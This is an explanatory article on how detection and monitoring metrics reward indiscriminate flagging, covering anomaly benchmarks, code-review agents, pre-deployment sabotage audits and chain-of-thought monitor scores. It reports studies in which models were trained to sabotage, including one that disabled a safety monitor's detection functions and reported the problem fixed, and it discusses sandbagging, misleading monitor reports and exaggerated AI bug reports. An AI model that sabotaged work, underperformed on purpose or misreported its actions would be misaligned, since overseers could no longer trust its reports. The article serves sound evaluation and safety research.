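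VUS has a smaller problem of this kind. A wider buffer enlarges the region where a flag earns credit, so noise gets a higher score. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that random scores averaged a VUS-PR of 0.03 without a buffer and 0.16 with a maximum buffer width of 128 points.

### A stress test with 41 attempts

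Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (July 2026) tested whether the best of several attempts with noise could compete with real detectors on these metrics. The main test used 250 time series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each containing one anomaly. The median anomaly is 101 points long, and the median share of anomalous points in a series is 0.34%.

For each series and metric, Lyu compared the best score from six real detectors with the best score from N noise attempts, where N was at most 41. The full set of 41 consisted of ten attempts with independent random scores, ten with random walks, ten with a single spike at a random position, ten with regularly spaced spikes, and one with a constant score. The table gives the share of series on which the best noise score was at least 90% of the best detector score.

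| Metric | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC family | 4–5% | 25–27% | 60–64% |
| VUS-PR and ordinary precision–recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| PA%K (K = 20 or 50) | 1–2% | 4–8% | 7–14% |

Noise rarely came close to the real detectors on any replacement metric with a single attempt, but with many attempts its success varied sharply between metrics. At N = 41, noise succeeded under VUS-ROC but failed under VUS-PR on 131 series, and the reverse never happened, although the same software package provides both metrics. Noise succeeded more often under affiliation-F1 than under point-adjusted F1, where it succeeded on about 76% of series.

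The affiliation metric is vulnerable because random noise already scores close to the target. A single random attempt had a median score of 0.68, and the best real detectors had a median of 1.00, so a score of about 0.90 was enough for noise to reach the target. The metric also gives high scores to detections that are close but wrong. In the median series, a detection shifted by four times the length of the anomaly still scored at least 98% of the best real score.

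ROC-family scores start at about 0.5 but vary widely between attempts. Lyu attributes this to there being only one anomaly per series. Neighbouring points in a random walk have similar scores, so the whole anomaly tends to rank high or low together. If its rank is roughly uniform, the AUC is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best real detectors had a median AUC of 0.99, so a random walk needed about 0.89, which it would reach 11% of the time. At least one of ten walks would succeed with probability 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%, close to the observed 60%. Independent random scores would almost never reach 0.89, because chance variation averages out over 101 points and the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

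A random walk that gets a high ROC AUC by luck can still score poorly on the precision–recall curve. Suppose it ranks the anomaly 10% of the way down a series of 30,000 points, which gives an AUC of about 0.9. About 3,000 normal points rank above the 101 anomalous ones, so precision never exceeds about 3%. The best real detectors had a median precision–recall area of 0.51. For the random walk to reach 90% of that, no more than about fifty normal points could rank above the anomaly.

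A drawback of comparing noise with real detectors is that 90% of a poor score is easy to reach. On range-AUC-PR, a precision–recall metric missing from the table, noise succeeded on 52% of series, but the best real detector scored below 0.6 on all of those series, with a median of 0.19. The few successes on VUS-PR also came from series where real detectors did badly. Poor detector scores do not explain the results for affiliation and the ROC family, since real detectors typically scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the series where noise matched them.

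The results on other benchmarks also depended on how well the real detectors did. On SMD, where the six detectors did best, 41 attempts succeeded on 7% of series under affiliation-F1 and on none under VUS-ROC. On NAB, which Lyu calls the hardest benchmark, 41 attempts succeeded on 25% of series even under VUS-PR, and on 35% under range-based F1. So a metric that resists noise on one benchmark may not resist it on another.

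Lyu also chose the best attempt separately for each series, which raises random scores more than choosing one seed for the whole benchmark would. Suppose each random walk has an AUC drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 on each series. A seed's average AUC over 250 series would then have a standard deviation of about 0.018, and the best of 41 such averages would be only about 0.54. The high success rates thus apply mainly to results on single series, or to tests with very few independent events.

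### Choosing the best seed, prompt or threshold

Selecting the best of many attempts follows the same formula as point adjustment. If each attempt has probability q of looking impressive by luck, the probability that at least one of N independent attempts does is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

A false-positive cap does not prevent this, as the earlier example of twenty random-flag runs showed. The effect is much larger when the test set contains only one anomaly. If a random walk is scored on such a set by TPR at a 1% FPR, the anomaly lands in the top 1% about one time in a hundred, and the TPR is then close to 100%. Otherwise it is usually zero. The average TPR is about 1%, as it should be, but the best of 41 walks would have a TPR near 100% about one time in three.

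Picking the best of many tries also inflates the scores of detectors that work. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts for a language-model judge, each with a true TPR of 60% at a 1% FPR, on a test set with 100 positives. Each measured TPR has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and the highest of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The researcher would report a TPR of about 67.5% for the best prompt, although all ten are equally good. With 1,000 positives, the reported TPR would be about 62.4%. The inflation is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same items, because their measurement errors are then positively correlated.

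Evaluators can also choose the threshold after seeing the results. Kim and colleagues note that researchers in their field often picked the threshold with the best F1 on the test data. This guarantees a detector with no information at least the always-flag score, and under point adjustment it selects the flag rate at which noise scores highest. Fixing an FPR cap in advance removes much of this freedom, but not if the researcher tries caps of 1%, 5% and 10% and reports whichever makes the detector look best.

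The same applies to settings within a metric. Sylligardos and colleagues propose a version of VUS that picks the most favourable buffer for each anomaly and detector. It subtracts the score expected from a random detector, but random scores still average 0.04 instead of zero because the buffer can be chosen to fit lucky fluctuations.

Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the seed, prompt, threshold and metric settings on one set of data and measuring the result on another. Otherwise, they can at least disclose how many versions they tried. In the example with ten prompts, the winning prompt would average 60% on new positives, the same as the other nine.

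## Agents that report everything

Many detectors are now agents, meaning language models that search a codebase for flaws, check a proof or question another model, and then return a verdict or a list of findings. They often give no score for each item. Without scores, an evaluator can measure the FPR of the agent's output but cannot adjust a threshold to set it at 1%.

Instructions give some control over how much an agent reports. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that finds more real bugs when told to share as many findings as possible, and raises fewer false alarms when told to report only critical and certain problems. But the effect of an instruction varies by model. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports that when three language-model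 checkers were told to be as lenient as possible, the false positive rate fell by 13.9 percentage points on one model, 4.1 on another and 1.8 on the third, where the drop could have been chance.

### Recall at a fixed number of reports

Suppose an evaluator plants one flaw in each of five functions in a 200-function codebase. An agent that reports all 200 finds every flaw, so its recall is 100%. Only five of its reports are right, so its precision is 2.5%.

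Now suppose an agent reports k functions picked at random. As with any random flagging, its expected recall equals the share of items it flags, here k/200, and its expected precision stays at 2.5%. Ten random reports have an expected recall of 5%, and 100 have an expected recall of 50%. A recall figure is hard to interpret without the number of reports behind it, as two hypothetical agents show:

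| Agent | Reports | Flaws found (of 5) | Recall | Recall of random reports | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 18.5% |
| B | 10 | 3 | 60% | 5% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Reports everything | 200 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |

Agent A has the higher recall and agent B the higher precision. The fair comparison gives both the same number of reports. If an agent makes k reports and T of them are right, then:

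- recall = T/5;
- precision = T/k;
- FPR = (k − T)/195.

Once k is fixed, recall, precision and FPR depend only on T, so an agent that finds more flaws does better on all three and cannot trade one for another. Recall at a fixed number of reports has a no-skill value of k/200 here.

Comparing agents by recall at k requires ranked lists that can be cut at k. If agent A's 40 reports are unranked, ten drawn at random contain one flaw on average, for a recall of 20%, compared with 60% for agent B. At k = 40, agent A does better. Filling agent B's 30 empty places with random picks from the other 190 functions adds 2 × 30/190, or about 0.3 flaws on average, for a total of 3.3 compared with agent A's four. The evaluator should therefore set k to the number of reports that someone will read.

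Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one report. An agent could list ten possible problems in a single report, or name the right function but describe a flaw that isn't there. Neither inflates the agent's score if evaluators count each claim separately and give credit only for describing the planted flaw.

Merging several runs also raises the number of reports. Ten independent random lists of ten functions each have an expected recall of 5% individually, but together their expected recall is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Merging can still help a reviewer that has real skill. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for code review, found that single runs miss different defects and that combining independent reviews into one report improved detection. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pools repeated readings of the same code and gives the FPR beside every recall figure, so a reader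 can see how much the FPR rose with recall.

*research sabotage in ml codebases* introduces Auditing Sabotage Bench, which scores auditors on ranked lists of five proposed fixes. Each auditor receives a machine-learning codebase that has a 50% chance of containing sabotage. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, put a correct fix first in 42% of the sabotaged cases and among its top five in 53%. Human auditors with help from a language model reached 38% and 54%. The four extra guesses added only 11 percentage points for Gemini, partly because honest but odd design choices took up places on the lists.

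The auditors also gave a probability that the code was sabotaged. Gemini flagged nearly everything as suspicious, and most of its probabilities were above 50%, so a yes-or-no verdict would have produced many false alarms. Its AUROC, which depends only on ranking, was still the highest at 0.77. Asking an agent for a probability lets the evaluator choose the threshold. The benchmark has only nine codebases, so these figures are rough.

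### An audit of five models

Some audits return one verdict on a whole model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audits that Anthropic runs before releasing a model would catch one that was sabotaging the company. They trained three models to sabotage it, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other models were benign. An automated auditing agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who did not know which were which then had two hours to classify the models.

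The human auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The auditor recovered the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

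| Method | Saboteurs caught (of 3) | Benign models accused (of 2) | Correct verdicts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with agent | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent alone | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Always-flag | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Never-flag | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The agent's row assumes that the agent accused neither benign model, because its average scores were clearly elevated for only one saboteur. Under that assumption, it got as many verdicts right as always-flag. Its verdicts still carried some information, unlike always-flag's, because its TPR exceeded its FPR by 33 percentage points.

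Flipping a coin for each verdict would give a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If the auditor had been told that there were exactly three saboteurs, there would be only ten possible answers, and a guesser's 1 in 10 chance would make a perfect score not very strong evidence of skill. The transcripts the auditor found are better evidence, because each saboteur had several that showed overt sabotage. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem as fixed.

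The result is weak evidence about false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accuses half of all benign models would still clear both of these one time in four. With both models correctly cleared, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is 78%. The two models were also not independent, because one was a fine-tuned version of the other. Both raised some red flags, and one gave a clearly false and misleading report when acting as a monitor.

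*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a similar blind game about models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. It also used five models. Some were benign, but at most four can have been, so even an auditor who accused none of the benign models could have a true FPR of up to 53%.

The choice of negatives also mattered in Anthropic's audit. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved far less than any of the five models. But the two benign models among the five also misbehaved significantly more than the released model, so a threshold just above its score would have flagged all five, as always-flag does.

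### Discrimination and willingness to flag

An agent that catches more positives than another may be better at telling positives from negatives, or it may simply flag more items. Signal detection theory, which researchers have long used to study human observers, measures these separately. It assumes that a detector gives each item an internal score for how suspicious it is and flags the item if the score exceeds a criterion, t. In the standard version, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for negatives and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for positives.

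Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and let z be the inverse of Φ. The detector flags whatever lies above t, so

FPR = Φ(−t) and TPR = Φ(d′ − t)

Applying z to both gives z(FPR) = −t and z(TPR) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second removes t:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

This measures discrimination. Willingness to flag is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two distributions:

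c = t − d′/2 = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The value of c is negative when a detector is biased toward flagging and positive when it is biased against flagging. The random-flag detector has TPR = FPR = r, so its d′ is zero at every r, and flagging more lowers its c. For always-flag, c is minus infinity. The formulas give no finite values when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so they cannot describe the human auditor's perfect score on five models.

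Mazaheri and Mazaheri applied these measures to language models that check mathematical reasoning. Human annotators had labelled 929 step-by-step solutions as correct and 929 as faulty, and the models judged each solution eight times. In the table, the FPR comes from 465 of the correct solutions and the TPR from all the faulty ones. Both d′ and c follow from the published rates.

| Checker | TPR | FPR | d′ | c |
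|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% | 18.5% | 2.2 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% | 23.2% | 2.0 | −0.28 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% | 69.1% | 1.4 | −1.18 |

Ministral caught the most faulty solutions but was the worst at telling faulty from correct, so a test without correct solutions would have ranked it first. If the normal distributions are a fair description, Ministral would catch only about 68% of faulty solutions at an FPR of 18.5%, where Qwen3.6-27B catches 90.8%. The 68% estimate depends on the shape of the curves, which one operating point isn't enough to confirm, and extending it down to an FPR cap of 1% would be even riskier.

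Ministral's high FPR came mostly from mistaken objections, not unusually strict checking. The researchers examined 50 of its false alarms by hand and judged 41 simply wrong. In one, the checker accepted a calculation as correct but then flagged its "unit isolation" as inconsistent. Eight others were defensible under a stricter reading, and one may have come from a labeling error.

In the study's main experiment, the checker audited one solution and responded to a request to repair it before judging a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, this lowered the FPR for all three models under all five wordings of the instructions, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The TPRs also fell, by 0.3 to 1.6 points under the main wording, so the lower FPRs alone don't show that the checkers improved. On Ministral, c rose from −1.18 to −1.02, while d′ barely changed (1.37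 to 1.40).

In all 15 combinations of model and wording, c moved towards flagging less, and the change was statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ was significant. Discrimination may still have changed, because d′ rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations and the test for d′ was half as sensitive as the test for c.

The lower willingness to flag was useful here because so many of the false alarms were baseless, but nobody had asked for it. An agent's false positive rate can change when a developer rearranges the software around it, so an evaluator has to measure the rate in the setup people will use.

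These were fairly small open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on cut the FPR of the two Qwen models to about 6%, and an earlier audit and repair lowered it further. But an earlier audit and repair raised the FPR of one of the two other models, which the researchers had excluded because instructions hardly changed their FPR.

### Rewarding recall alone

Suppose a developer trains an agent with a reward of one point for every flaw it finds and no penalty for false reports. Any report with some chance of being right raises the expected reward, so the best policy is to report every function. In the example with 200 functions, this earns all five points without any ability to recognise a flaw. With a penalty of one point per false report, reporting everything would score 5 − 195 = −190, and a report would raise the expected reward only if it were more likely right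 than wrong.

OpenAI's CriticGPT shows how easily extra claims can raise a detection rate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe training this early critic, based on GPT-4, to comment on errors in code. For most of the training examples, contractors had deliberately inserted subtle bugs. The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but the comparison did not hold the number of comments fixed. McAleese and colleagues' first explanation for the lower human score is that the reviewers wrote fewer comments.

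In the CriticGPT study, the chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in a critique. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers, but less often than ordinary ChatGPT.

CriticGPT's developers trained it on contractors' rankings of overall critique quality, rather than rewarding recall alone. The contractors were told to prefer accurate and concise critiques. This training made the critic more cautious, and on one set of natural bugs it became less thorough than ChatGPT. The developers then added a search step that generated several critiques, scored each on its predicted quality plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it criticised, and chose the one with the highest score. A larger bonus produced critiques that reported more real problems and more spurious ones, so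 the bonus worked like a threshold. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models.

They did use a suitable baseline elsewhere, for answers that one contractor had rated flawless but in which the critic found a problem. A second look with the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, while a second contractor working without a critique gave a similarly low rating in only 6%. The 6% shows how often a fresh review alone would change the verdict, so the critic probably contributed most of the difference, though a confident critique may also have swayed some contractors.

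Trębacz and colleagues, working on a later reviewer at OpenAI, deliberately gave up some recall because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks that grade code while a model is in training, they instead prioritize catching errors, even if the checks flag too much. They therefore advise against using one checker for both purposes.

The later reviewer's comments led authors to change their code in 52.7% of cases. This rate only roughly measures precision, since an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody counts the bugs the reviewer missed.

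### AI-written reports to curl

A bug bounty creates similar incentives for people, because it pays for confirmed vulnerabilities and usually charges nothing for a wrong report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ran one for years. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that by September 2025 they were getting three or four reports a week and quickly dismissed most of them.

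Many reports from that period were AI-generated and described problems that did not exist. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, summarised a talk in which Stenberg blamed the hope of a large payout: "that's why every report is labeled critical." The curl project began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts the next day. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

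Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April, after the bounty closed, invented vulnerabilities had nearly disappeared, though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The maintainers confirmed 15–16% of these reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the AI-written reports began. Closing the bounty removed the reward for submitting reports that were unlikely to be confirmed, but AI models also improved over the same months, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

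By late October, curl was getting about ten new reports a day for a stretch, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). In response, the maintainers made all but the most serious reports public so that outsiders could help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this as a survival strategy for an overloaded team.

AI agents now mostly report real defects but exaggerate what they are. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent curl 45 findings that it classed as security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

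| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The precision is 11% if a positive is a vulnerability and 91% if it is any real defect. In the completely wrong finding, the suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call defects vulnerabilities. The confirmation rate is low partly because curl had recently tightened its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Stenberg notes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that human reporters also struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

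The scanner also reported 23 findings as ordinary bugs, so it did not label everything a vulnerability. The maintainers had not yet assessed those 23 when Stenberg wrote. Whether the labels carry information depends on how many of them are vulnerabilities. If none is, the scanner correctly labeled all five vulnerabilities among its 68 findings, at an FPR of 40/63, or 63%. If two or three are, vulnerabilities are about as common among the 23 as among the 45 findings labeled vulnerabilities, and the labels did no better than chance.

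## Scores that give no credit for indiscriminate flagging

On average, a detector with no information has equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Several scores use this fact so that flagging more items at random does not raise the score. They are useful for summarising a detector in one number. However, each has a weakness, and one recent score for AI monitors can give random flagging 0.8 out of 1.

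### Balanced accuracy and TPR − FPR

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Always-flag, never-flag and random flagging at any rate all score 0.5, because their TPR and TNR add up to 1.

TPR − FPR equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it contains the same information but is zero when there is no skill. Peirce proposed it as a skill score in 1884, and Finley's tornado forecasts score 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52 on it. The statistician William Youden proposed it again for medical tests in 1950, and medical researchers call it Youden's J.

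The real detector in the 1,000-item example, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1%, has a balanced accuracy of 0.795 and a TPR − FPR of 0.59. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 36% has the same scores. The second detector finds 35 more positives but raises 324 false alarms instead of nine. Both scores give a percentage point of either rate equal weight, which few users would do. Net benefit, which weighs hits against false alarms by their consequences, can distinguish the two detectors.

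Neither score changes with prevalence, so evaluators can compare results across test sets with different proportions of positives. This also means users cannot tell from either score that positives are rare. The real detector still scores 0.59 when one item in a thousand is positive, even though fewer than 6% of its flags are correct.

### The Matthews coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which the biochemist Brian Matthews introduced in 1975 for predictions of protein structure, is the correlation between a detector's flags and the true labels:

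MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and random flagging scores zero on average. For always-flag and never-flag, the formula gives 0/0, which evaluators conventionally count as zero. A detector that catches 60 of 100 positives and wrongly flags 9 of 900 negatives scores (60 × 891 − 9 × 40) / √(69 × 100 × 900 × 931), or 0.70.

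Writing p for prevalence and r for the detector's flag rate, the formula becomes:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √[p(1 − p) / (r(1 − r))]

When positives are rare, a detector with many false alarms flags far more items than there are positives, which lowers its MCC. The detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 36% scores only 0.36. The real detector's MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.18 when one item in a thousand is positive, so MCCs from test sets with different prevalences are not comparable.

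The MCC is also unreliable for detectors that flag almost everything or almost nothing, because r(1 − r) is then close to zero, which magnifies a small difference between TPR and FPR. On VendorBench-100, the image detector dima806_ai_vs_real flagged everything except two real photographs. Its TPR − FPR is 0.10, but its MCC is 0.28, not far below the 0.32 of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised no false alarms. The 0.28 depends on those two photographs, and a detector that passed two of the 100 images at random would get the same result about one time in 24.

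### The area under the precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under it is larger when the highest-scoring items are mostly positives, so it suits searches for something rare. Random scores have an expected precision of p at every threshold, so the no-skill area is about p, or 0.10 in the example.

A yes/no detector's precision-recall curve has only two steps. The real detector finds 60% of the positives at 87% precision. Finding the other 40% requires flagging everything, which lowers precision to 10%. The usual step-by-step calculation of average precision gives 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.56.

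A constant-score detector scores p under the same calculation. Some code instead adds a point at recall 0 and precision 1, then joins the points with straight lines. The constant-score detector then scores (1 + p)/2, which is 0.55 when p is 0.1 and almost as high as the real detector's score.

An area under the precision-recall curve of 0.56 is good when 10% of items are positive and no better than chance when 56% are. A reader therefore needs the prevalence to interpret the area.

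### Adjusting a score for chance

Any score can be rescaled so that a random detector gets zero and a perfect one gets 1. If V is the detector's score, V_random the expected score of a random detector and V_max the best possible score, the adjusted score is:

(V − V_random) / (V_max − V_random)

Sylligardos and colleagues take this formula from clustering research, where a random grouping of items matches part of the correct grouping by chance. For balanced accuracy, it gives (V − 0.5) / 0.5, which is again TPR − FPR.

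The adjusted score depends on which random detector the evaluator subtracts. In the 1,000-item example, the real detector's accuracy is 95.1%. Compared with a coin flip, which is right half the time, its adjusted accuracy is 0.90, but never-flag, with an accuracy of 90%, would get 0.80. A random detector with the same flag rate as the detector under test is a better reference. For the real detector, this reference flags 6.9% of items at random and has an accuracy of 84.5%, which lowers the adjusted score to 0.68. This version is called Cohen's kappa, and it gives always-flag and never-flag a score of zero.

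The table compares the scores on the 1,000-item example.

| Score | Always-flag | Never-flag | Random-flag at rate r | Real detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.795 |
| TPR − FPR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy adjusted for chance at the same flag rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
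| TPR × TNR | 0 | 0 | r(1 − r) | 0.594 |

The values for random flagging are averages over many runs. Across individual runs at r = 50%, TPR − FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.05 on this test set, so a score of 0.10 would be only weak evidence of skill.

### g-mean² and the monitoring of AI reasoning

The last row of the table is the basis of a score for AI monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model, the monitor, can read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan's team at OpenAI, introduced g-mean² to measure how well this works. The score is TPR × TNR, the square of the geometric mean (g-mean) of the two rates.

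The g-mean is the geometric mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Always-flag has rates of 1 and 0, and never-flag has rates of 0 and 1, so both score zero. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post, recommends the g-mean over F1 because the g-mean separates the quality of monitoring from how often the model misbehaves. If 99.9% of responses are bad, always-flag has an F1 above 0.999 but a g-mean of zero.

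Random flagging at rate r has a g-mean² of r(1 − r), which is positive for any rate between 0 and 1. A coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest value random flagging can reach. A g-mean² of 0.25 can therefore mean no skill, even though the scale starts at zero.

The product applies when an evaluator can label each response, for example by checking whether the model cheated on a coding task. OpenAI's suite also contains process evaluations, which test whether the reasoning shows the steps needed to solve a problem. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses evaluations from the suite on 12 models but reports only sensitivity for the process evaluations, so a monitor that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on them.

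### Why the intervention version has two arms

A third kind of evaluation tests whether a monitor can tell that something in the prompt influenced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a sentence to some medical questions telling the model that most of its colleagues favour a particular wrong option. The model answers each question many times with this cue (the intervention arm) and many times without it (the control arm). The monitor reads the reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer.

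No one can label the individual responses with certainty. Suppose the model chooses the cued option 50% of the time with the cue and 40% without it. At least a fifth of the cued answers in the intervention arm are due to the cue, but the evaluator cannot tell which ones. Writing p₁ and p₀ for the two percentages, the minimum share attributable to the cue is:

s = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (50% − 40%) / 50% = 0.2

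A perfect monitor might flag only a fifth of the cued answers, so the score divides the monitor's TPR on cued answers by s and caps the result at 1. The full formula is:

g-mean² = min(1, TPR / s) × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

TNR₀ is the share of control responses that the monitor leaves unflagged. These responses had no cue to influence them, so every flag is a false alarm. TNR₁ is the same share among intervention responses that did not give the cued answer.

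Lewis-Lim and colleagues explain that separate rates prevent a monitor from scoring well by avoiding false alarms only in the control arm. With 30 responses per arm and 15 cued answers in the intervention arm, a monitor that flags every response to a prompt with a cue, and no others, wrongly flags 15 intervention responses and no control responses. Pooling the negatives would give it a TNR of 30/45 and a score of 0.67. With separate rates, its TNR₁ is zero, so its score is zero. Always-flag also scores zero because both its TNRs are zero, as does never-flag because its TPR is zero.

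The protection fails when the model gives the cued answer every time it sees the cue. The intervention arm then contains no negatives, and the rules treat the undefined TNR₁ as 1. The monitor that flags whenever there is a cue gets a perfect score on such a question, even though it was never tested on an answer that the cue did not influence.

### Random flagging under the cap

Dividing by s also changes the score for random flagging. A monitor that flags a share r of all responses at random has a TPR of r and both TNRs equal to 1 − r, so in large samples it scores:

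min(1, r / s) × (1 − r)

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.2, the first factor is 1 and the second is 0.8, so the monitor scores 0.8 without reading anything. For s up to one half, the best random rate is r = s, which gives a score of 1 − s. Above one half, the best rate is 50%, which gives a score of 1 / (4s).

| Minimum share due to the cue, s | Best random flag rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.95 |
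| 0.2 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 |

Small samples lower these values, because the monitor sometimes flags none of the cued answers and scores zero on that question. With 12 responses per arm, six cued answers and s known to be 0.2, random flagging at 20% averages about 0.53, still more than twice what a coin flip gets under plain TPR × TNR.

The original rules did not exclude questions with a small s. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the 2025 paper kept every question on which the estimated total effect, p₁ − p₀, was above zero. It withheld a test's result only if fewer than 10% of the questions met that condition. If a cue has no effect, about half of the estimates still come out above zero by chance.

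Questions with no real effect can also lower a careful monitor's score. In one of OpenAI's tests, a hint encourages a model to give a wrong answer on purpose, and g-mean² seemed to drop late in the model's training, when the hint's average effect had fallen towards zero. Guan and colleagues found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones hinted at. A monitor that correctly finds no influence in such responses has a TPR of zero and scores zero, while random flagging can score close to 1.

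In April 2026, the team introduced a stricter rule that divides the 30 responses per arm into 18 for selecting questions and 12 for scoring. To pass, a question's estimated effect must exceed 1.96 times its standard error on the 18 and be above zero on the 12. In the example with rates of 50% and 40%, a question would pass the first step only about one time in ten. In the OpenAI test with the hint, so few questions now pass late in training that the team no longer reports a score there.

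The new rule removes most questions with a small s, but it sets no minimum for s. A question can pass the first step with an estimated s of 0.22 if the model gives the cued answer all 18 times with the cue and 14 times without it. The estimate from the 12 scoring responses can be even lower.

Other studies use different cut-offs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues select questions on separate responses but require only an effect above zero. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) does the same for single questions and reports a test set only if its overall effect exceeds 5 percentage points. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sets a minimum effect because estimates from weak cues are mostly noise. A minimum effect for each question also limits how small s can be, because p₁ is at most 1 and so s is at least p₁ − p₀.

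### An upper and a lower bound

The cap is generous because it assumes that the monitor flagged the right responses. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the capped TPR is an upper bound on causal recall, the share of answers caused by the cue that the monitor catches. They also derive a lower bound:

max(0, (TPR + s − 1) / s)

Suppose the cue caused 20 of 100 cued answers and the monitor flagged 20 of the 100. Causal recall could range from 0%, if the monitor flagged none of the answers the cue caused, to 100%, if it flagged all of them. An OpenAI research note published the same month derives equivalent bounds.

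The table uses each bound in turn as the TPR factor, with s = 0.2.

| Monitor | TPR on cued answers | TNR in both arms | Score with upper bound | Score with lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the answers the cue caused | 20% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Flags 20% at random | 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Flags 90% at random | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With the lower bound, random flagging can score at most s/4, so never more than 0.25. But even a perfect monitor scores zero when s is 0.2. No formula can fix this, because the responses do not show which answers the cue caused. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing cued answers that the model almost never gives on its own. If p₀ is zero, s is 1 and the bounds are equal.

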